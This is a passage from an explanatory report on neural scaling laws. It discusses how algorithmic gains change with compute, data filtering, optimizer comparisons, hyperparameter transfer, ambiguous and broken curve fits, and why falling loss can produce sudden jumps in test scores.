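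The refit has limits too. Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the graph's colours only to within about 0.01, and they left out five runs with unusually high losses and very little data for their size. Newer formulas, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), can fit other sets of runs more closely. But the remaining uncertainty about the exponent is small compared with Kaplan's error. If compute grows 10,000-fold, Epoch AI's 80% interval implies a model about 90 to 140 times as large, while Kaplan's rule implies one 830 times as large.

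## Do improvements measured in small training runs hold in large ones?

Some improvements in training reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by the same factor at every budget. Others save more as budgets grow, and some save less and eventually do harm. Developers usually try new methods in small runs, but a single small run can't show how the saving will change with budget. Poor tuning can also make a steady saving seem to shrink, or hide a real decline.

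### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, treats a new method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, the new method needs C/f(C). The improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C, and scale-independent otherwise.

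Suppose the loss above the irreducible level falls as a·C^(−α) under the old method and as a′·C^(−α′) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) = k·C^(1 − α/α′)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, for example, a method that halves the compute bill at 10^18 FLOP cuts it by a factor of 20 at 10^24. If the new method has the smaller exponent, the gain eventually falls below 1, and the old method is better from there on.

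The gain needn't follow a power law. The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's first shrank and then grew as compute increased. If the old method stops improving, f(C) is undefined for losses that the old method can't reach.

### Small gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues first measured common improvements one at a time on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they recorded how much compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

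| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains gives 3.55. But when the researchers reversed all these changes at once, to recreate something like the 2017 Transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the gains gives 21.7 for this comparison, but they measured 7.9. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the changes in the table, because the step from the LSTM to the older Transformer contributes a factor of about six to both figures.

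This is probably because developers choose the parts of a design to suit each other. An old part can therefore hurt performance more in a modern network than it did alongside other old parts. For example, the optimizer Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used a different optimizer.

The amount of overlap between the gains is less certain than these figures suggest. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, but reading the gains off individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9.

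### The Transformer's growing advantage

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. To see whether the Transformer's advantage changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For every design, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a power law to the best values.

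The fits assume an irreducible loss of 1.9. The loss above that level fell as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The formula for f(C) then implies that the Transformer's gain should nearly double with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the fitted laws to the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77, compared with earlier estimates of 20 to 60 for such budgets.

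The older and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093. The difference implies that the modern version's gain grows by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the paper treats the two as scaling alike. Switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, gave a gain of 1.67 at small scale and had little effect on the exponent, although gradient descent was less stable.

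The comparison between Transformers and LSTMs depends on how well each network was tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. A more thorough search at every size might find settings that let LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the gap between the two scaling exponents.

### Can this explain a 22,000-fold gain?

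In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The small experiments account for very little of this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds rough published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts models, but still accounts for a factor of only about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

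Scale-dependent improvements could account for most of the gap. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the fitted laws give a 352-fold efficiency gain for the move from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule. Switching to Hoffmann's rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the scale-independent improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or between 11 and 12 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes provide 88% of those doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only about 20-fold. By comparison, Moore's law would make hardware 32 times as efficient over ten years.

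All of this extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the usual rule it used about 2×10^17 FLOP. The typical 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The paper also varies the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860, which includes Ho's estimate but also much smaller figures.

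The authors' revisions have also changed the figures. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930, about twice the latest figure. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought, draws on an earlier version in which the Transformer's gain at 2017 budgets was 91.

The estimate of 22,000 is also uncertain. Whitfill argued in 2025 that better algorithms and larger budgets tend to appear in the same models, and that correcting for this may lower the estimate by a factor of about ten. The extrapolated total would then exceed the progress it is meant to explain. The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range they covered, but it is still unclear how much of the historical progress came from this.

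### Progress relative to which method?

Measured progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with a larger budget and changes nothing else. If that design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, its measured progress against ordinary Transformers is zero. But relative to an LSTM trained to the same loss, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That growth comes from the increasing budget, since the design stays the same.

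The size of the gain also depends on which model's budget we hold fixed, as it did when hippke slowed down a new chess engine and sped up an old one. By the paper's fitted laws, the older Transformer could use about 1/230 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an older Transformer trained with that budget. The paper's figure for this step is about 1,300, which is close to 1,400.

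A scale-dependent improvement may bring little benefit in a small test, or even do worse than the old method, so a researcher without a large budget might discard it.

### Mixture-of-experts models may gain more with scale

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks called experts. A small routing network sends each token to a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without using much more compute per token. An ordinary model, called dense, uses all its parameters for every token.

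Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train and measure at small sizes, so Gundlach and colleagues used a constant gain of 2 for them, based on earlier studies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found instead that the gain over dense models grows with compute when the model uses the same small share of its parameters for each token. In its law, the gain is a power of this share, called the activation ratio, and the exponent changes with the logarithm of the compute budget. The researchers fitted the law to models with gains below 6, and it also described held-out models with larger gains.

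According to Forethought, this law gives a gain of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP, while another study of models with many small experts gives about 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies the gain grows with compute, yet the larger figure comes from the smaller budget, so the two are hard to reconcile. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) adds that extra experts sometimes change mainly the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, and a gain that came only from a better constant wouldn't grow with compute.

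If the gain at 2023 budgets was 7 instead of 2, and the gains multiply, the total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. Progress relative to dense Transformers would also no longer be zero. But some of the better ways of using experts came after 2023, so they can't explain earlier progress.

### Data filtering may lose its benefit

Most developers build their training data from a web archive such as Common Crawl, using filters to remove pages that look repetitive, badly written or uninformative. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

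Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text for different lengths of time, repeating the text in the longer runs. The unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. With a 15-million-parameter model, it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions, but with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five after enough training.

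Filtering leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it more often, and the model learns less from each repetition. Unfiltered text contains more to learn, but a small model seems to lack the capacity to learn from the poor pages without getting worse at the good ones. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding documents whose words they had shuffled. These documents raised the loss of a 15-million-parameter model, but they lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model trained for about 11 billion tokens in all but the most extreme case, where they outnumbered the normal text eight to one.

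The benefit of filtering depends on the supply of text as well as on compute. With a billion-parameter model and the 670-million-token sample, unfiltered text began to give better results than text selected by one common filter after about one pass through the sample. This took three passes with a 2-billion-token sample and ten with a 10-billion-token sample. When an 80-million-parameter model was trained on the largest sample, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text.

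Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and predicted that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest known training run. They extrapolated in two ways, each using a straight line that fitted its data almost perfectly, and got similar answers. But the full archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, and Kaplan's line for the best model size also fitted its data almost perfectly. The experiments also covered only dense models, with no later training stages. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter at smaller budgets.

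### Do the gains from new optimizers shrink?

The optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Their developers and others have claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, or more.

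Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size, they calculated how many more tokens AdamW needed to match each alternative's loss. They tuned hyperparameters one at a time, keeping each change that helped, until no further change did.

Many of the earlier claims that other optimizers were faster came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several of those studies had used the settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW almost twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared almost twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

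Even that advantage shrank with model size, from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A scaling law that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But the advantage of SOAP and Muon grew when models of the same size trained on more text. Results from partway through training could not be used to predict the final ranking, because the loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell.

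Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking advantage comes from using the wrong settings for larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero) for larger models. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the settings constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even adjusting Muon's settings with a rule that works well for AdamW reduced its speedup to less than 1.1 times at the largest size.

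Small errors in the settings matter so much because loss changes slowly with compute. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, lowering it by 2% takes about 50% more compute, so a 2% difference in loss is enough to account for a 1.4-fold speedup.

The two studies don't settle whether the advantage lasts. Wen and colleagues tuned settings directly for models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters and extrapolated them to 1.2 billion. They checked the extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been worse. But bad extrapolation can't explain the whole decline, because the advantage had already fallen from 1.4 to about 1.3 at the sizes they tuned directly. The studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of text, and neither tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

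### Rules for transferring settings

The best-known rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones is maximal update parametrization, or µP. It adjusts a network's starting weights and learning rates according to its width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. This is meant to make the learning rate that works best in a narrow model also work best in a wide one.

Each output of a layer is a sum with one term for every input. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and with d inputs the sum grows only as the square root of d. Starting the hidden layers' weights at a size proportional to 1/√d keeps the size of the outputs steady as d grows. Updates to the weights push the terms in related directions, so their effects add up and the total change grows in proportion to d. µP therefore divides Adam's learning rate in these layers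 by the width. A layer eight times as wide gets an eighth of the learning rate, so each update still changes the layer's output by about the same amount.

Without such a rule, the developer uses one learning rate for all the parameters and, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains, must retune it at every target size. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows, for a simplified network with only linear layers, that the best learning rate under µP settles to a constant as width grows, whereas it shifts with the standard set-up.

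The theory behind µP holds the batch size and the number of training steps fixed while width goes to infinity. In practice, developers train larger models for longer, often with larger batches. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in practical set-ups such as language models. After that, weight decay rather than µP keeps the updates steady across widths. They conclude that µP acts mostly as a warmup, and that a modified warmup schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites recent research which found that µP works mainly early in training and stays effective for longer only if weight decay is adjusted.

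Qiu and colleagues had to add a rule for weight decay as well. Under µP theory, weight decay shouldn't change with width, but dividing it by the width worked much better. For some newer optimizers, the best learning rate still drifted as width grew from 128 to 4,096. Applying the optimizer to blocks of fixed size or directly limiting the size of each update removed most of the drift. The researchers warn that µP may still need a correction when width changes by more than a factor of ten, because a larger study with Adam found that µP can set the learning rate much too high.

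A simpler fix may work nearly as well as full µP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that, with a single change, the standard set-up transferred settings about as well as µP did. µP is still useful in practice, but its success in one experiment doesn't show that its theory is right, or that it will work with a different optimizer or a much longer run.

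### What thorough tuning recovers

Tuning each small model thoroughly is another way to avoid misleading comparisons. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to their hyperparameters, and needed to try 256 combinations per model size to get an accurate scaling law. The share of randomly chosen combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions of change that affect the loss near its best value, fell to about one as models grew.

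Uneven tuning could make a useless method look like an improvement that fades with scale. If researchers tune the new method carefully but leave the old one at its default settings, those settings will hurt the old method most in small models. The new method's apparent advantage will then shrink in larger models, even if it was never better. Qiu and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which settings that work well for a small model work badly for a large one and hide a real improvement.

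Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues tested thorough small-scale tuning on an old question about Transformers, whether to rescale the signals before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

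The researchers tried about 510 hyperparameter combinations for post-norm at each of two sizes, 4 and 34 million parameters, and 128 at 134 million. For pre-norm they tried 128 at each of the three sizes. The whole experiment used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and pre-norm improved faster over the range they tested. These results agree with the field's eventual choice of pre-norm, which the researchers already knew when they ran the experiment.

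The fitted laws were much less useful for predicting which design would perform better at far larger sizes. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own irreducible loss, the laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. Estimates of the irreducible loss also varied widely between repeated samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, even though the resulting curves agreed well near the data. The researchers therefore based their choice of pre-norm on its easier tuning and better performance at the sizes they had measured.

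## Can several curves fit the same data and disagree beyond it?

The forecast for post-norm depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss, and the measured runs weren't enough to confirm or rule out that assumption. An invented example shows how much such an assumption can matter. Two scaling laws both give a loss of 3.0 at 10^20 FLOP and 2.7 at 10^21. One is a pure power law, so its loss falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. The other has an irreducible loss of 1.8, and the excess above 1.8 falls by 25% with each tenfold increase. If x is the number of tenfold increases above 10^20 FLOP, the first law is 3.0·0.9^x and the second is 1.8 + 1.2·0.75^x.

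| Compute (FLOP) | Pure power law | Law with a floor of 1.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 3.2×10^20 | 2.846 | 2.839 | 0.007 |
| 10^21 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 2.430 | 2.475 | 0.045 |
| 10^24 | 1.968 | 2.180 | 0.211 |
| 10^26 | 1.594 | 2.014 | 0.419 |

Between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the two laws predict losses that differ by at most about 0.007, which is less than the 0.01 precision with which Epoch AI could read losses off Hoffmann's graph. But reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 7×10^23 FLOP under the first law and 1.7×10^26 under the second, about 240 times as much. A loss of 1.7 takes about 2.5×10^25 FLOP under the first law and is impossible under the second.

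### Other fits that are nearly as good

Researchers usually run their fitting program from many starting points and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how much the forecast would change with a different fit that was almost as good. They fitted a law with only three constants to synthetic data and found two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the fitted range, the two differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

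To be certain about the 1%, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed a search that couldn't overlook a better fit. They rewrote the law so that raising any constant also raises the predicted loss. Within any block of possible values for the constants, the prediction is then lowest when every constant is at its minimum and highest when every constant is at its maximum. If even the closest predictions in that range missed the data by more than the best fit so far did, they discarded the block. Otherwise they split it in two and repeated the test on each half.

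They also fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs. Among fits at least as good as the standard procedure's, forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range of forecasts, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points produced a better fit than 3,125.

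These figures are extremes, so they don't show how wrong a typical forecast would be. They also look more alarming as amounts of compute than they would as losses, because loss changes slowly with compute. The calculation treats each measured loss as exact, but repeating the training runs with different random seeds would give slightly different losses, and so a somewhat different range of forecasts.

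### Regimes and bottlenecks

In the invented example, one more run at 10^22 FLOP could tell the two laws apart, because each follows a single formula at every compute budget. Real curves can also change slope, and then even a law that fits the earlier data perfectly may predict poorly after the change.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness and colleagues, had already described the three stretches of Zhao and Ren's error curve, calling them the small-data, power-law and irreducible-error regions. Wrong labels, among other things, can cause irreducible error. Hestness and colleagues had reached that region only in toy problems, so their results on real applications did not show where the power law would end. When *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) later estimated how much data various fields would need, it had to set its accuracy targets using expert opinion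 and earlier estimates of the irreducible error.

Theory offers one reason the slope can change within the useful part of the curve. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) identify two kinds of scaling, either of which can occur with data or with model size. While data is the bottleneck, the loss of a fixed-size model falls as a power of the amount of data, D, with an exponent that depends on the data set. They call this resolution-limited scaling, because the model is learning a smooth surface in finer and finer detail. Once data is plentiful, the model's size becomes the bottleneck. More data then only reduces random error, and the gap between the loss and the limit for that model size shrinks in proportion to 1/D. They call this variance-limited scaling. The exponent has risen to 1, but the curve flattens because the limit for a small model is well above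 the irreducible loss.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that two kinds of scaling occur at the same time in simple regression models. The bottleneck resource has an exponent that depends on the data and the model, while the other resources have an exponent of 1. A law fitted while data was the bottleneck therefore gives the wrong exponent once model size becomes the bottleneck.

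Some researchers use the exponents to infer whether model size or data is limiting performance. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concluded that its chemistry models were now limited more by data than by parameters. If so, making the models larger would achieve little without more data.

It isn't clear how well this theory describes language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three competing explanations for resolution-limited scaling, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes uncertainty about how such theories carry over to large language models. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that sequences of separate tokens don't form an obvious smooth surface. They trained transformers to predict random walks on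 a network of points with no power laws in its structure. The loss still followed a power law, so quite different causes can produce the same kind of curve.

### Why a break is hard to see in advance

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows the slope to change. With a single change of slope, or break, it reads

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

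where x is the quantity being scaled, y is the measure of performance, a is its limit, and d is the position of the break. Well below d, the large bracket is almost exactly 1, so the exponent is c₀. Well above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c₁·f gives (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

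If c₁ is negative enough, the curve reverses direction and performance gets worse. An ordinary power law can't reverse, so it couldn't have described the largest Oware networks, which played worse than smaller ones.

The formula also shows why data from before a break may contain no sign of it. Suppose a break raises the exponent by 0.1, and the largest run in the fit is at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, it changes the excess loss in that run by about 1%, which is easy to mistake for a slightly different exponent. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the change is about one part in a trillion, which no experiment could detect.

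Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained transformers to add four-digit numbers. The curve steepened at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of it accurately only when the fit included points at 720 or more examples. Each point was already an average over more than 1,000 training runs.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and learning rate. They tested it on a puzzle in which a network must discover which four of 40 bits determine the answer, and makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. They then generated noise-free artificial data from the fitted curve. Even with this data, they could predict performance beyond a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

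### When fresh data runs out

A forecaster can sometimes predict a break using information other than the fitted curve. For example, a developer who knows how much text is available can easily calculate the budget at which training will have to start repeating it. The Chinchilla formula can't describe the effect of that repetition, because its single data term treats ten billion fresh tokens the same as one billion tokens read ten times.

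Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two. Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

where N and E mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula, T is the number of examples the model sees, including repeats, and D is the number of different examples. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L₀ is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.4. The Chinchilla formula has no such ceiling, so its predicted loss goes to infinity as the data shrinks to nothing.

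The three terms of h are penalties for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its limited data. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h. If there is also enough data to make the overfitting term negligible, and the model sees each example once, the law reduces to the Chinchilla formula.

Longer training reduces only the second term, which disappears with unlimited training and leaves the penalties for limited model size and overfitting. As the model grows, the size penalty falls and the overfitting penalty rises, so their sum is smallest when α·a/N^α equals γ·c·N^γ/D^δ. The best model size therefore grows as D^(δ/(α+γ)), and a model larger than that does worse however much compute it gets. In Bryant and Liu's experiments with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. A forecaster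 using a law fitted to fresh data would have expected performance to keep improving with model size.

Bryant and Liu tested their law on four experiments of their own and five published sets of language-model runs. They tested it twice on each, holding out roughly a tenth of the runs. In one test they held out the runs with the most compute, and in the other those with the most unique data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the next best formula's error was typically about 1.5 times as large. The two exceptions were the small language models trained on children's stories, when they held out the runs with the most compute, and the handwritten digits, when they held out the runs with the most unique data.

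The Chinchilla formula's errors depended heavily on whether the training runs repeated data. When Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute, the formula's typical error was about 2% on Hoffmann's runs and about 18% on the runs trained on children's stories.

The new law's overfitting term is meant to capture the effect of scarce data, but it may still include problems caused by the training recipe, such as the fixed weight decay used for the earlier law for limited text. Bryant and Liu stress that each fit holds for one architecture, one kind of data and one recipe. With better settings, the overfitting term could be much smaller.

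### What one extra constant can change

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the benefit of more data is the same for small and large models. *Skaling*, which a team at Meta published in August 2026, tested this by estimating how the benefit of data changes with model size. It should not change at all under the Chinchilla formula, but larger models mostly gained more. The team therefore added one constant, k:

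L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main sets of runs, the fitted value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

The team's most practical test used 14 groups of runs from the Farseer data set, each with a different number of tokens per parameter. The team held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted every formula to the rest. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

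| Formula | Constants | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law for each group | 3 per group | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |

The Chinchilla formula was least accurate between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range that includes its own recommended ratio of 20. An error of 3% matters because even a 2% difference in loss can correspond to 50% more compute.

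In another test, on the team's own runs, the Chinchilla formula explained over 99% of the variation in held-out runs within the fitted range. But on three runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten times the largest budget in the main data set, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula. On seven larger Farseer runs, the two formulas had similar errors, 2.5% and 2.3%. The extra constant also made little difference on Hoffmann's original measurements, where k came out close to 1.

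The two formulas can imply very different ways to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. On the Farseer data, the optimal numbers of tokens per parameter they predict differ about tenfold at ten times the largest fitted budget, and 100-fold at the budgets of frontier models. As budgets grow, the new formula's predicted optimum falls on the Farseer data but rises on the team's own data.

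The runs also could not show how much of the loss is irreducible. Fitted to the team's data, the Chinchilla formula gave an irreducible loss of 1.75, while the new formula gave 1.14. A smaller k and a higher irreducible loss both make the loss fall more slowly at large scale, so a lower irreducible loss can offset a smaller k. Separating the two effects would have required runs large enough for the loss to level off, and none were.

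### The choice of fitting window

The result also depends on which runs a forecaster includes. If a pure power law is fitted to the invented curve with a floor of 1.8, the exponent is 0.046 between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, 0.025 between 10^23 and 10^24, and 0.015 between 10^25 and 10^26. Each fit could look good over its own range, but extrapolating any of them to larger budgets would give a forecast that is too optimistic.

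*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows that several curves can fit the same data and disagree beyond it, even when the data cover a narrow window. The researchers first fitted training curves with a single exponent, then split each window in two and fitted the halves separately. The exponent was always smaller in the later half, although each half covered only about a doubling in the amount of training. They note that a fit that explains nearly all the variation doesn't prove that the exponent is constant.

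Leaving out the smallest runs can improve a forecast, since they are furthest from the target and often have the worst settings. But with fewer runs over a shorter range, noise affects the fitted exponent more, and a curve is harder to tell from a straight line. If fits over different ranges of compute give different exponents, the curve probably bends, and even the exponent from the largest runs may not hold at larger budgets.

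### Flexible formulas and simple ones

Flexible formulas often predict better when the curve really bends. The formula proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* extrapolated better than all four simpler formulas it was compared with on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks.

But with enough breaks, a broken power law can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. In one of the image tasks, its error on the held-out points was more than twice that of a plain power law. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that flexible formulas predict reasonably well across many data sets, but their extrapolations remain inherently uncertain.

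A curve can predict well within the fitted range and still fail beyond it. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a small neural network predicted held-out runs from Hoffmann's data with about half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. They chose the held-out runs at random, so most were within the range of the runs used in the fit. The network would probably be less useful at a hundred times the compute, because nothing in it requires the loss to keep following a power law. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so a single exponent is only an average. The separate curves fit better, but they can't predict the loss for a model size that nobody has trained.

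How well a formula extrapolates depends more on its assumptions than on its number of constants. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the full formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of its rivals were simplified versions that could in principle fit the same curves equally closely, but they mostly predicted worse because they left out some of its assumptions, such as how performance levels off when one input is scarce. Similarly, adding Skaling's one constant to the Chinchilla formula helped more than adding Farseer's four, although Farseer's law may simply be harder to fit, according to the Skaling paper.

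An extra constant is therefore worth including if it represents an effect that shows up in the data and improves predictions of runs larger than those in the fit. The number of breaks in the unified law was chosen this way, by fitting smaller runs and checking the result against larger ones. This protects against adding breaks that only follow noise, but it can't reveal a break beyond the largest run.

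Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the simplest formula, a separate power law for each ratio, predicted the large Farseer runs slightly better than Skaling did. A developer who intends to keep the ratio fixed may need only that power law, but it can't show whether a different ratio would be better.

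## Does a law for training loss carry over to test scores, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

An accurate law for training loss can still lead to a poor forecast of test scores, because the link between loss and score differs from test to test. The law also doesn't cover compute used for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Researchers have fitted separate curves to both, but have checked most of them only a short way beyond the fitted range.

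### How a steady fall in loss can produce a jump in scores

Suppose that a test question takes ten steps to answer, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct output, so a model with a loss of l on each step gets a step right with probability e^(−l), and all ten with probability e^(−10l). Suppose also that the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

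| Compute, relative to the first model | Loss per step | Score on one-step questions | Score on ten-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

The ten-step score barely moves at first, then gains more than 20 points from each of two later increases. A forecaster with only the first two models might conclude that such models can't do the task. On one-step questions, the same models improve fastest at the start. The loss falls by the same proportion throughout, so a forecaster couldn't predict this difference from it.

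Giving credit for each correct step would remove this particular jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites research in which changing the measure removed such jumps, but also tasks on which they remained.

Test scores can also stay flat while the loss falls. A model may still be guessing on a multiple-choice test, or it may have reached a ceiling because some of the official answers are wrong. Average loss covers all kinds of text, so it can fall because the model improved at things the test doesn't measure.

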